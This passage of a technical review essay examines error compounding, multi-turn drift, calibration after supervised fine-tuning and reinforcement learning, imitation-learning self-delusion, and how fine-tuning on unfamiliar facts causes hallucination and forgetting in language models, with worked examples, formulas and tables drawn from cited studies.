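Language models may recover from their mistakes without any special training. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model trained on Wikipedia continue either real article text or text it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and increasingly so as the preceding text got longer. The difference was only about 1 per cent on automatic measures and did not widen. Human raters saw a gap of about 1 per cent in quality and 3 per cent in how well the continuation fitted the preceding text. When the researchers shuffled the words of the preceding text, the model did noticeably worse at first but improved as it wrote more, which they called self-recovery.

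The automatic measures mostly compare word patterns, so they don't measure whether a continuation is true. In one sample, the model continued its own text about the Australian air force officer Frank Headlam by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City". The sentence is fluent, and a model could produce many like it without lowering its score.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using GPT-2. They let it write up to 512 tokens and compared its probabilities at each step with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert. The accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, and they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. But the total was only about 1.4 to 1.7 times what it would have been without accumulation, depending on how GPT-2 chose its tokens. In the theoretical worst case, it would have been hundreds of times larger.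 The two studies' measurements of the effect are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, at least for a few hundred words of ordinary prose.

A wrong step usually ruins a calculation, whereas a story can continue sensibly after an odd sentence. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models which write one token at a time are "doomed" because the chance of a flawless output shrinks with every step. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and no error can be undone, the chance of complete success falls to half after 69 steps. At 0.999, this takes 693 steps.

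Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary with a number for each of a list of common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it was full of errors.

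Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it need not come from a lack of practice at recovering. A model that has learned to continue patterns may continue a pattern of wrong answers. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning trained them on their own attempts, or because their earlier reasoning was absent from the conversation and they worked out each turn afresh. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If its errors were independent and permanent, that would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. Training and reasoning can therefore reduce compounding, and LeCun's calculation doesn't set a fixed limit.

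### Drift caused by a model's own earlier turns

In conversation, a model often answers before it has all the facts, and its early guesses stay in the context. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about videos. Models abandoned a wrong answer on the next turn 61.5 per cent of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5 per cent of the time after giving it for four or more turns. Harder questions also produce longer runs of wrong answers, so these figures don't show that repetition makes a model more likely to keep its answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Deleting a model's earlier replies let it solve some mathematics problems that it otherwise failed. In some of the failures, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to the final answer.

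Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, measured how much this lowers accuracy by giving Qwen3-8B the same mathematics problems in three ways. It solved 90.3 per cent when it saw the whole problem at once, 87.4 per cent when the problem came in pieces in a single message, and only 66.0 per cent when the pieces came one per turn and the model replied to each. Splitting the problem therefore did little harm, and most of the loss came from the conversation. Replacing the model's early replies with neutral placeholders brought its predictions closer to those it made for the whole problem.

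They also presented the complete problem with a wrong solution in the assistant turn, which cut accuracy from 90.3 to 33.0 per cent. When the same wrong number appeared as a hint from the user, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent. This suggests that a model relies more on words in its own turn than on a user's, although a solution may also influence it more than a hint.

To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues used a form of on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy of the same model as the teacher. The student reads the conversation, including its own early guesses, and writes a final answer. The teacher reads the whole problem in one piece and scores the student's answer token by token. Only the final answer counts towards the loss, since the model wrote its earlier replies before it had all the facts. About 6,000 mathematics conversations were enough for a large improvement.

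| Further training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, whole problem | Mathematics, one piece per turn | Five other kinds of task, one piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 66.0 | 36.8 |
| SFT | 93.2 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 74.8 | 35.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 90.3 | 82.5 | 49.7 |

The SFT model trained on the same conversations, so it had also read its own early guesses, and only the final answers it learned to produce came from elsewhere. On mathematics, SFT gave no improvement in the turn-by-turn setting, but on the other tasks it gave most of the gain that on-policy distillation did. Practising on its own final answers therefore helped the model a lot on mathematics and modestly on the other tasks. After on-policy distillation, a planted wrong solution lowered accuracy only from 90.3 to 89.3 per cent.

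Qwen3-4B improved much less on mathematics, from 55.3 to 56.9 per cent. *MAIGO* (2026), which uses a similar method but trains the mid-conversation replies too, also beat SFT on mathematics, tool use, database queries and Python. Both studies cut complete problems into pieces, whereas real users change their minds and correct themselves. The teacher in Lin and colleagues' method is the same model given a cleaner version of the problem, so it can't correct mistakes the model would make even with that version.

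## Can a model learn honest confidence from an author who knows different things?

A model can go wrong even when it copies an author faithfully. How sure an author sounds depends on what that author knows. A model that copies the wording without having the same knowledge may sound certain when it is guessing, or say "I don't know" when it could have answered.

### Guessing and withholding

Leo Gao set out the problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum. (Behaviour cloning is the name in imitation learning for what SFT does.) Suppose a human expert can ask a question whenever they lack information. An expert with better common sense than the model will rarely need to ask about common sense, and a model that copies the expert will ask just as rarely. It then has to act without information that the expert had. If h is the missing information and x is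 the text, the model's distribution is

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as drawing a value of h with the probability the model assigns to it, then writing what the expert would have written after observing that value. The model guesses the missing fact and then writes as if it had looked it up.

The reverse happens when the model knows more than the expert. It asks unnecessary questions and then decides no better than the expert would have. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it can hide what a model can do. One model can have both problems in different subjects. The gap can also be in skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its author will use a calculator as rarely as the author did. Developers could put the missing information in the prompt, but much of what people know in a conversation is implicit, and if the developers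 forget something, the model's output won't show it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to facts in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a rule for turning the graph into answers. If the graph already includes the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training on that answer teaches the model to report facts it has. If the graph lacks the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer without having the fact. Data writers usually can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from ChatGPT's answers. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee, 2024) did find that a small model gave more wrong answers after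 training on a larger model's data than after training on its own.

Goldberg (2023), in an essay that expands on the talk, limits the argument to requests that depend on the model's own knowledge, such as a question about the causes of flu. The argument doesn't apply to summarising a text the user supplies or writing a story. Goldberg also describes the opposite error, in which a model that copies GPT's answers may learn to say "I don't know" when GPT lacked the answer but the model has it. Developers can't easily write better examples of saying "I don't know", because they would need to know which answers the model lacks. They can teach it to decline all questions about people, for example, but that is a poor substitute.

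### What the two errors cost

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions people ask it. For the other 40 per cent it can only guess among 20 equally likely options, so its guess is right 5 per cent of the time. If it copies an author who always answers, it will be wrong on 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent, of all questions.

Now suppose the author says "I don't know" to 40 per cent of the questions, regardless of which ones the model can answer. The model learns to answer only 60 per cent of the time. It will give a wrong answer to 22.8 per cent of all questions (0.60 × 0.40 × 0.95) and withhold an answer it knows on another 24 per cent (0.40 × 0.60).

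| When the author says "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Withheld, though the model knew | Withheld, and the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.0 | 38.0 | 0 | 0 |
| On 40% of questions, unrelated to the model's knowledge | 37.2 | 22.8 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| On 70% of what the model doesn't know and 20% of what it does | 48.6 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| On exactly what the model doesn't know | 60.0 | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |

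In the second row, the model makes fewer mistakes only because it answers fewer questions. It answers 60 of every hundred questions and gets 22.8 of those 60 wrong, which is the same 38 per cent error rate as before. Copying the author's caution has made the model less useful without making its answers more trustworthy. Real authors are probably closer to the third row, since a fact that is obscure to a person is often obscure to a model too.

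### Calibrated about what the author would write

All of this can happen even when the model makes good predictions. Suppose the author who always answers is always right and begins every answer with "I am certain that". The model correctly learns to give this phrase a probability near 1. On a question it can't answer, it then gives each of the 20 options 5 per cent, which is also correct, because over many such questions the author chooses an option with a probability of 5 per cent 5 per cent of the time. If the author instead says "I don't know" to 40 per cent of the questions and the model can't tell which ones, it correctly gives "I don't know" a probability of 40 per cent every time.

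The SFT loss is lowest when the model's token probabilities match how often the author writes each token, given the information available to the model. Those probabilities are calibrated as predictions of the author, but the resulting sentences express far too much confidence in their claims. On the questions the model can't answer, its responses express certainty and are right one time in 20. More data of the same kind will not fix this, because the same probabilities would still minimize the loss.

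Someone who can see the token probabilities could detect the model's doubt, but only at the token where it makes its guess. After that, much depends on how the model treats that guess.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe how a model can come to believe its own guess, which they call self-delusion. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns to predict these rounds without being told where the prize is. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

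The model then plays in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, which is reasonable given what it knows, but it then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. The real chance is one half. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box the player opens, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. They are wrong for the model, which opens box 1 half the time in either case. The correct calculation is

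$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\tfrac12$$

In the theory of causality, do(a) marks the action a as an intervention. Conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence about whatever normally leads to it, such as an expert's knowledge. Under an intervention, the action still has its effects but is not evidence about its usual causes. A model should condition on what others do and treat its own choices as interventions.

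Evidence from the world may not correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A noisy expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator that conditions on its own choices starts by giving arm 3 a 20 per cent chance of being the best. If it pulls arm 3, it multiplies the odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. If arm 3 then doesn't pay, it divides the odds by three. The imitator ends up more confident in arm 3 after a failure (33 per cent) than it was before the pull. If it treated the pull as an intervention, the same failure would lower its estimate to about 8 per cent.

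In one of three simulated runs with conditioning, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though arm 1 was the best. In another, it settled on arm 2. With interventions, it was mostly choosing arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has to guess who wrote a research paper and writes "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text often named an author because they knew who it was, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in later sentences.

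SFT on a well-informed author's text could strengthen this habit, because it teaches the model that the names and dates in an assistant turn come from someone who knew them. Lin and colleagues saw a large drop in accuracy after planting a wrong solution in Qwen3-8B's own turn. That result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since a model might also follow a planted solution simply because it is continuing the text.

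### When self-delusion disappears

If the model can see everything the expert used, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. For example, once somebody tells the model where the prize is, its own pick adds no evidence. The difference is also small when the visible information nearly determines the answer, such as when a question comes with a passage containing the answer. Goldberg exempts this kind of request from the argument about guessing.

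In other cases, neither a larger model nor more demonstrations will help, because even a perfect predictor of the expert makes this mistake, called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues contrast it with the problem DAgger solves, in which the learner encounters unfamiliar situations. That problem shrinks as the learner's predictions approach the expert's, but self-delusion remains as long as the expert knows something hidden from the model.

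Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's choice, but the record contains the model's own choice and its real outcome. In the box game, the model's pick is right only half the time, so the model stops treating it as evidence. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this training because the recording no longer applies once the model chooses differently from the expert.

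Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need an expert if it trains repeatedly on its own actions and what followed them. They prove this for a simplified setting and confirm it with small models playing simple games. In a conversation, however, a model can give a false name and often nothing that follows will expose the error. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The benefit of such training therefore depends on outside feedback, such as a score or a correction.

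### Two ways to score confidence

The usual test of calibration sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 per cent of them right, and gives another 50 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

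A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time could attach "62 per cent" to every answer and have an ECE of zero, but the confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

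The model that copied the always-certain author gets very different scores depending on where we look for its confidence:

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer it picks | 0 | 0.98 |
| "I am certain", read as 100 per cent | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| A fixed 62 per cent for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |

An experiment that uses only token probabilities could therefore find excellent calibration in a model whose sentences are badly overconfident.

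### Familiar answers and overconfidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how calibration depends on what a model already knows. They sorted the training questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into known and unknown by questioning Llama3-8B repeatedly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions that ranged from entirely unknown to entirely known.

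Calibration on OpenBookQA and two other tests got worse as the set contained more known questions. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, until the model averaged more than 85 per cent confidence even on its wrong answers. With unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77. Three other models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in calibration.

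These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and Schulman's prediction, although they appear to. Wang and colleagues measured confidence as the model's highest output probability, while Gao and Schulman's argument mainly concerns what a model says and when it chooses to answer. Good token probabilities after training on unknown material are compatible with the worked example, where the model correctly gave each option 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues' tasks also required an answer every time, so they couldn't show whether a model had learned to guess when it should have said "I don't know".

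The overconfidence from familiar data is harder to reconcile with the advice implied by Schulman's argument, which is to train a model only on answers it already knows. Such data may prevent one kind of overconfidence and cause another. If a model trains only on questions it can answer, its first choice is always correct. The SFT loss keeps pushing the probability of that choice towards 1, and the model may become just as confident on questions it can't answer.

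That can't be the whole explanation. After ordinary SFT on all the OpenBookQA training questions, known and unknown together, Llama3-8B was 84.8 per cent accurate with an ECE of 0.112. Its confidence kept rising steadily after its accuracy had stopped improving, which suggests that it was also overfitting, or fitting the training questions more closely than was useful for new ones.

Deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues had more success when they kept all the questions but limited how confident the model could become on the apparently known ones. One version of this method lowered the ECE on OpenBookQA to 0.025 without reducing accuracy. Applying the limit to every question lowered accuracy, which supports their view that familiar and unfamiliar answers need different treatment.

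### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

Gao expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration, because an agent that is too confident or too cautious earns less reward. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, March 2026) seems to show the reverse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways and tested it on seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and common-sense questions.

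| Further training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Their explanation is that SFT fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data, while RL keeps raising the probability of whatever earns more reward, so even a small advantage can eventually push an answer's probability close to 1. DPO has a similar effect because it widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers.

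The results support the first part of this explanation better than the second. Qwen3-4B had already gone through RL before the experiment, and further RL slightly reduced its ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The experiment shows that SFT can repair a poorly calibrated model, but it doesn't include a version from before the original RL, so it can't show how much of the poor calibration came from RL.

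This SFT also differs from the kind that Gao and Schulman warned about. The training and test questions came from the same seven tasks, which are good conditions for learning probabilities from frequencies. On mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data included this follow-up question too, so the model had direct practice in judging whether answers were right, which it would not get from copying an author's confident prose.

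For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues used self-distillation, training Qwen on its own correct answers, which mainly protected its skills. Training on the original solutions to the mathematics problems cut its accuracy on them from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent, whereas training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6 per cent. Keeping only correct answers excludes questions the model never gets right, which, by Wang and colleagues' reasoning, might have made it overconfident. No such effect appeared, possibly because of the separate Yes/No question.

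Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up an answer. Xie and colleagues let the model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Before SFT, its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25 to 31 per cent. After SFT, the same change raised the share from about 2 to 84 per cent. With a threshold of 0.7, the model gained 95 per cent of the benefit of looking up every question while looking up 58 per cent of them.

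Whether RL teaches a model to admit ignorance depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of success earns 0.05 points on average, so the model should always guess. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training commonly has this flaw. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess loses 0.9 points on average, and guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above one half. Gao's expectation is reasonable for this second kind of scoring, though Gao also warned that good rewards are hard to design. Goldberg points out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't earn a reward for saying it, so it may first need some examples to copy.

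### Confidence from a better-informed teacher

On-policy training doesn't remove the knowledge gap if the teacher has information the student lacks. In some forms of on-policy distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given the correct solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that the student learns the teacher's certainty without the evidence for it.

The choice of loss can make this worse than SFT. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are right 60 and 40 per cent of the time as far as the student can tell. The teacher has seen the solution and gives the right answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. SFT on the teacher's answers would bring the student to 60 per cent for the likelier one, which is calibrated. On-policy distillation often minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's choices rather than the teacher's. The best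 the student can do is then

$$q(a)\propto \exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[\ln p_T(a\mid z)]\bigr)$$

where z is the extra information, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. This gives the likelier answer about 80 per cent, although it is still right only 60 per cent of the time. In this case even the token probabilities are overconfident.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the more information the teacher had, the fewer expressions of uncertainty the student kept. Students that kept fewer also did worse in mathematics, although a similar method had made models more accurate and less hesitant on science questions and coding. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), proposes that a teacher can safely use extra information if the student can work it out from what it will see in use, but that the information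 is harmful if the student would have to assume or memorise it.

A model's own stated confidence can also be a poor source of training labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared training a model on those labels with training it on labels from a probe, a small program that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. On one tenth of the questions, the original model was right 14 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 68 per cent. Training on its own stated confidence raised that average to 76 per cent, while training on the probe's estimates lowered it to 30 per cent, which was still too high but much more accurate.

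## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts make a model hallucinate?

If Schulman is right, fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know should make it hallucinate more. Experiments have mostly confirmed this, but "hallucinate" covers two different failures. The model may forget something it used to know, such as that Milan is in Italy, and start placing the city in Greece. It may also guess when it should admit ignorance, such as by inventing a singing career for an obscure Danish archer it never knew anything about. The main studies measure different mixtures of the two, so it matters how each one defines hallucination.

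### Sorting known facts from unknown ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-M, a Google model with no chat training, and short questions built from an online database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?" To sort the questions by whether the model already knew the answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in total. They call this method SliCK.

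| Category | What the model does before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Its most probable answer is always wrong, but some samples are right | 17% |
| Unknown | It is wrong in all 170 attempts | 36% |

The "unknown" label was reliable. In experiments that trained the model on a single category or the natural mixture, it answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions correctly.

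Each training set had 6,142 questions with correct answers, and Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of those answers were unknown to the model. No person, place or thing appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned before fine-tuning. They therefore treat a fall in test accuracy as a sign of hallucination about existing knowledge.

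The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. Accuracy fell later, as the model memorised them. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs, compared with a fall from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent when every training example was highly known.

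A simple formula fits the results across training sets and epochs:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and N is the size of the training set. With a training set split evenly between the two, the formula gives 40.6 per cent when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4 per cent when it has learned every example. The measured fall, from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent, was about the same size.

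Models trained on maybe-known facts scored higher overall than models trained only on highly known facts, the ones a model knows most securely (43.6 against 40.5 per cent). The difference came mainly from maybe-known test questions, where the model scored 69.9 per cent after training on maybe-known facts and 60.1 per cent after training on highly known ones. Practice at retrieving facts it knows less securely seems to help a model retrieve more of them.

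### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

What a model does with a question it could never answer is a separate matter. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from what a model can learn from a training example when it has no way of connecting the question with its answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best blind guess of this kind is

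$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example i and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For SFT, the solution is simply the mixture of answers that the unfamiliar examples contain. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mixture whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the answers A, B, C and D were equally common within both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions. In the second, the familiar questions were the same, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were all B or C. Both fine-tuned models usually favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters,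 and the second's moved towards half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

The researchers then used trivia questions to test whether they could change the fallback to something more useful. They trained one model on correct answers only, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and it said "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained a third model on just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned them without regard to familiarity. This model said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its training resembles copying an author whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's own.

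Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-and-half set. The model trained without relabelling answered every test question and got 43.0 per cent right. The model trained with relabelling answered 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Out of every hundred questions, wrong answers therefore fell from 57 to about 22, while right answers fell from 43 to about 36. Relabelling also prevented the loss of accuracy late in training. After 50 epochs, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent.

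Reinforcement learning also produced fallbacks, which depended on the scoring, as expected. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when doing so scored 0.

Their last experiment shows that the source of the text also matters for a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on Llama 2's own answers and another on GPT-3.5's, with an automatic fact-checker scoring both sets. Llama 2's answers about unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so a reward model built on Llama 2 learns from them to give unfamiliar claims low scores. GPT-3.5 is often right about subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2, so its answers can train the reward model to give such claims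 high scores. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. In biographies, 64 per cent of statements were true after reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on Llama 2's answers, against 53 per cent with the other. For film and book plots, the figures were 80 and 54 per cent.

### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also study forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts.

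Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93 per cent within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78 per cent. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell more, from about 64 to 43 per cent.

The researchers considered three explanations. The model might have learned a general habit of answering questions when it didn't know the answer. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts might have interfered with old facts that had similar internal representations.

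To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it trained on a million of the recombined names, its score on real places it used to know had fallen by 39 points. With random identifiers, that score fell by between 0 and 4 points across training sizes from a thousand to a million facts.

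A shortage of space can't explain the difference, because a million identifiers should take up at least as much room as a million names. The researchers also replaced the countries with invented names or identifiers, but this hardly changed the results. Name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and identifiers a drop of 4. The size of the drop depended on how much the new place resembled real ones.

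They confirmed this with intermediate cases, in which they replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. (The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

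| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Training also shifted the model's representations of real places. The shift reached about 5 per cent while the model learned the format, whether the data used identifiers or name-like places. It stayed at that level with identifiers but grew to about 11 per cent with name-like places.

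### How one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject x, such as Milan, has an internal vector $k_x$, called its key. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has an output vector $u_y$. The memory W adds up one product for every stored fact:

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}\,W\,k_x$$

Here f(x) is the stored answer for x, and $s_y(x)$ is the memory's score for answer y to a question about x. The model outputs the answer with the highest score.

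Suppose the model now trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a, such as "Bergadena is in Greece". One step of SFT changes the memory by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_j^{\top}$$

where η is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. This is the usual SFT correction. Its effect on an old subject h is

$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

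The first inner product measures how strongly the step pushes towards answer y. The second, the overlap between the two subjects' keys, determines how much of that push carries over to the old subject. If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, a step that raises the score of Greece by 1 for Bergadena also raises it by 0.7 for Milan. With an overlap of 0.05, the score for Milan would rise by only 0.05.

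Milan is safe as long as Italy's lead over its nearest rival is larger than the accumulated disturbance. Thousands of new facts push in different directions and partly cancel out, so Kaplan and colleagues estimate the total from the sum of the squared overlaps:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_j\langle k_j,k_h\rangle^2$$

$m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Doubling every overlap doubles the disturbance, and so does quadrupling the number of added facts. A fact with a small lead is easier to lose, which fits the larger fall on maybe-known facts.

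The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that the keys stay fixed. In the experiments, however, the researchers reused the same countries many times, and the representations moved. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the derivation predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

Even that claim has a limit if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, the sum of squared similarities is at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it is at most 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, yet the model lost about 4 points after training on them and 10.3 after training on the 10,000 names. Perhaps all the model's vectors share something that raises their similarity without affecting how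 the model recalls facts. The formula explains why overlap should matter, but these similarity scores are too crude a measure of it.

### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

If the problem is interference, developers could limit it by restraining how the model's predictions change. Kaplan and colleagues did this with a form of self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy of it as the teacher. They then continued training on all the facts, with an added penalty:

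$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\bigr)$$

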